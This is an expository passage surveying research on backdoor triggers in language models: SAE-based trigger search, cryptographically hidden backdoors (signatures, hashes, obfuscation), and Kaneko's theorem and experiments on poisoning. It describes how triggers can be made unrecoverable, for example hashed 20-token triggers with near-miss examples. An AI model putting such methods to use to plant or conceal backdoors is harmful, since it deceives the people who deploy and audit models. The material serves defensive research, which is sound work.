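In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for triggers that depend on what a prompt means, such as the idea that the year is 2028, which a prompt can convey in many ways. They assumed that the defender knows the target reply, and searched over concepts inside the model instead of tokens.

The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activations down into a large number of features. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations and a short description of the texts in which it appears, such as "astrological signs and their associated traits". The simplest of the methods works much like HotFlip, with features in place of tokens. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the target reply with respect to the activations, averaged over ordinary prompts, and dⱼ the direction of feature j. Then:

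score of feature j = dⱼ · g

The score estimates how much the loss would change if the defender added a little of that feature to the activations. The most successful method optimises a combination of features directly:

minimise over v:  L(target reply, with D · v added to the activations) + λ · Σⱼ |vⱼ|

The matrix D contains the directions of all the features, and v gives the amount of each. The penalty keeps most of these amounts close to zero, so a person can read the result as a short list of concepts.

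Qin and colleagues tested this on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with toy backdoors. One model refused to answer if the prompt mentioned fruit, and the search found features for berries, nuts and other fruits. Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and features for both were among the top three. For the last model, one researcher planted the trigger and another had to find it knowing only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The top features included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts that combined these features in different ways and correctly worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

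In more realistic settings, the methods failed in the same way as searches over strings: they found changes to the activations that produced the behavior, but not its actual cause. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The search found changes that made the model warn users about bananas, but none of the leading features had anything to do with peanuts. They also searched for changes that would make an ordinary Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons. The search succeeded, but Mars wasn't among the ten strongest features.

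Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence, because the toy models always gave the same reply and the replies contained hints about the triggers. In the fruit model, though, the simpler method also worked without the hint, when given only "I won't answer". The failures are also hard to interpret, because neither involved a planted backdoor with a hidden condition.

### Backdoors protected by cryptography

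Better methods might eventually recover triggers based on style or meaning. But an attacker can use cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient method can uncover, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

One of the two backdoors described in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker chose. A defender who can only send inputs and read outputs can't distinguish this model from the original, because finding an input on which they differ would require forging a signature. A defender with the weights might notice the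 check but still couldn't produce a trigger.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The result covers simple models that compute a set of randomly chosen features and train only the final step, but it doesn't cover transformers. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers for these features from a distribution with a secret pattern. The numbers look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the secret, assuming that a problem related to learning with errors is hard to solve. Learning with errors is the task of recovering secret numbers from equations that are only approximately correct.

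In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) protected a backdoor by building cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, according to Kaneko. The defender can read every weight but can't find an input that activates the backdoor.

A model could hide its trigger the way websites protect passwords, by storing a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The model would hash part of the prompt and compare the result with the stored value. A nearly correct guess gives a completely different hash, so near misses can't guide a search. The trigger must also be hard to guess, because a defender who found the hash function in the weights could test strings without running the rest of the model. A fast enough machine could try every three-token string, but a random string of 20 tokens would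 take too long to find.

Nobody has proved the assumptions behind these backdoors. Secure signatures and hard-to-reverse functions can exist only if P is not equal to NP, which is unproven. The protection therefore lasts only until someone finds an efficient attack on the scheme. An attacker could then switch to another scheme for new models, but couldn't change copies that a defender already has. A variant of learning with errors also underlies the main US standard for encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

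### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied a different task in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function from a known class and changes its output on a few inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. The defender has the altered function and must decide whether an incoming input is the trigger.

Defence is possible if an efficient method can learn any function in the class from examples. The defender runs the suspect function on random ordinary inputs, learns a copy from the results, and compares the outputs of the two functions on the incoming input. If the attacker changed the output for one input in a million, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a changed input. The copy would therefore almost certainly learn the original behaviour, and would probably disagree with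 the suspect function on the trigger. This argument depends on the trigger being a typical input, because the copy could be unreliable on a strange string that ordinary users never type.

Christiano and colleagues also proved a negative result for a much broader class of functions, all those that circuits of reasonable size can compute. The attacker uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. The defender then can't efficiently recognise the trigger, even with the complete program. The result assumes that such obfuscation is possible, and the known ways to build it rest on further unproven assumptions.

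### What an attacker can hide by poisoning

In all these constructions, the attacker directly controls the weights, the randomness or the function itself. Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data can't get the same protection.

The proof is short. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs according to the rule V and trains a model to write the target whenever V(x) = 1. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M writes the target in response to x, and 0 otherwise. The trained model then defines a rule of its own:

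h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the backdoor works, h is nearly the same as V. The training procedure received no information about V except the labels in S, so it must be a method for learning V from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure. The result has the same guarantees on missed triggers and false alarms, so it can't simply answer "no" to everything.

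The attacker therefore can't have a rule that is both easy to install and hard to learn. Poisoning can install only rules that an efficient method can learn, and the defender needs no more examples to learn such a rule than the attacker used. Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read a key that is part of the prompt, and a key outside the prompt can affect the weights only through the labels.

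The proof also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. Clean-label poisoning seems to break this condition, because the training data contains the trigger only in texts that already belong to the target class. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors that attackers write directly into the weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes one such backdoor, called Lazarus.

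Kaneko tested the theorem with secret keys on four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each input contained a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the backdoor was supposed to activate if:

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

The multipliers wᵢ were the attacker's secret key. In the easy version, one multiplier was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on the number at one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 multipliers were random, so changing one number slightly can reverse the result. For example, suppose there are only two numbers, with multipliers 3 and 7, and replace 1024 with 10 and 512 with 5. The input (4, 5) gives 47, which leaves a remainder of 7 and activates the backdoor. The input (5, 5) gives 50, which leaves a remainder of 0 and doesn't activate it.

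The table shows the accuracy of the attacker's and defender's models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Version | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

In the hard version, the attacker's models memorised most of the training examples but didn't learn the rule, so the backdoor was useless on new inputs. The defender's models couldn't learn the rule either. Sixteen numbers are too few for real cryptographic security, so this result concerns ordinary training and doesn't show that every efficient method would fail. Half of all possible lists were triggers, whereas a real attacker would want a backdoor that rarely activates by accident.

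Kaneko then tested three published attacks whose triggers are properties of the text. One uses sentence structure, one uses writing style, and one, called BITE, uses a statistical pattern spread over many words. The accuracies are averages over the same four models.

| Trigger | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 86% | 84% |
| Style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern | 90% | 88% |

A string search can fail to recover these triggers, but given labelled examples, the defender's models learned to recognise them about as well as the attacker's models did.

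### Getting the examples

The defender in Kaneko's theorem must already have representative examples of the trigger, which is what trigger reconstruction is meant to find. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests that examples could come from deliberate attempts to provoke the model or from investigations after an attack. A platform that has logged an attack might have enough examples, but someone auditing a newly downloaded model usually has none. PICCOLO helped to find examples in the experiment with several required strings, but the defender there already knew the target and still struggled with the longest conditions.

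The learned rule may also add little for a defender who knows the target, because they can already check whether an input is a trigger by running the suspect model and seeing whether it writes the target. They would still have to work out which inputs to try first.

An attacker can poison the training data to make a random string of 20 tokens a trigger, and include near-misses so that parts of the string have no effect on their own. A defender with a few triggered prompts could find the string by looking for the text they share. Without any examples, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the defender would have about 3 × 10¹⁰³ strings to search.
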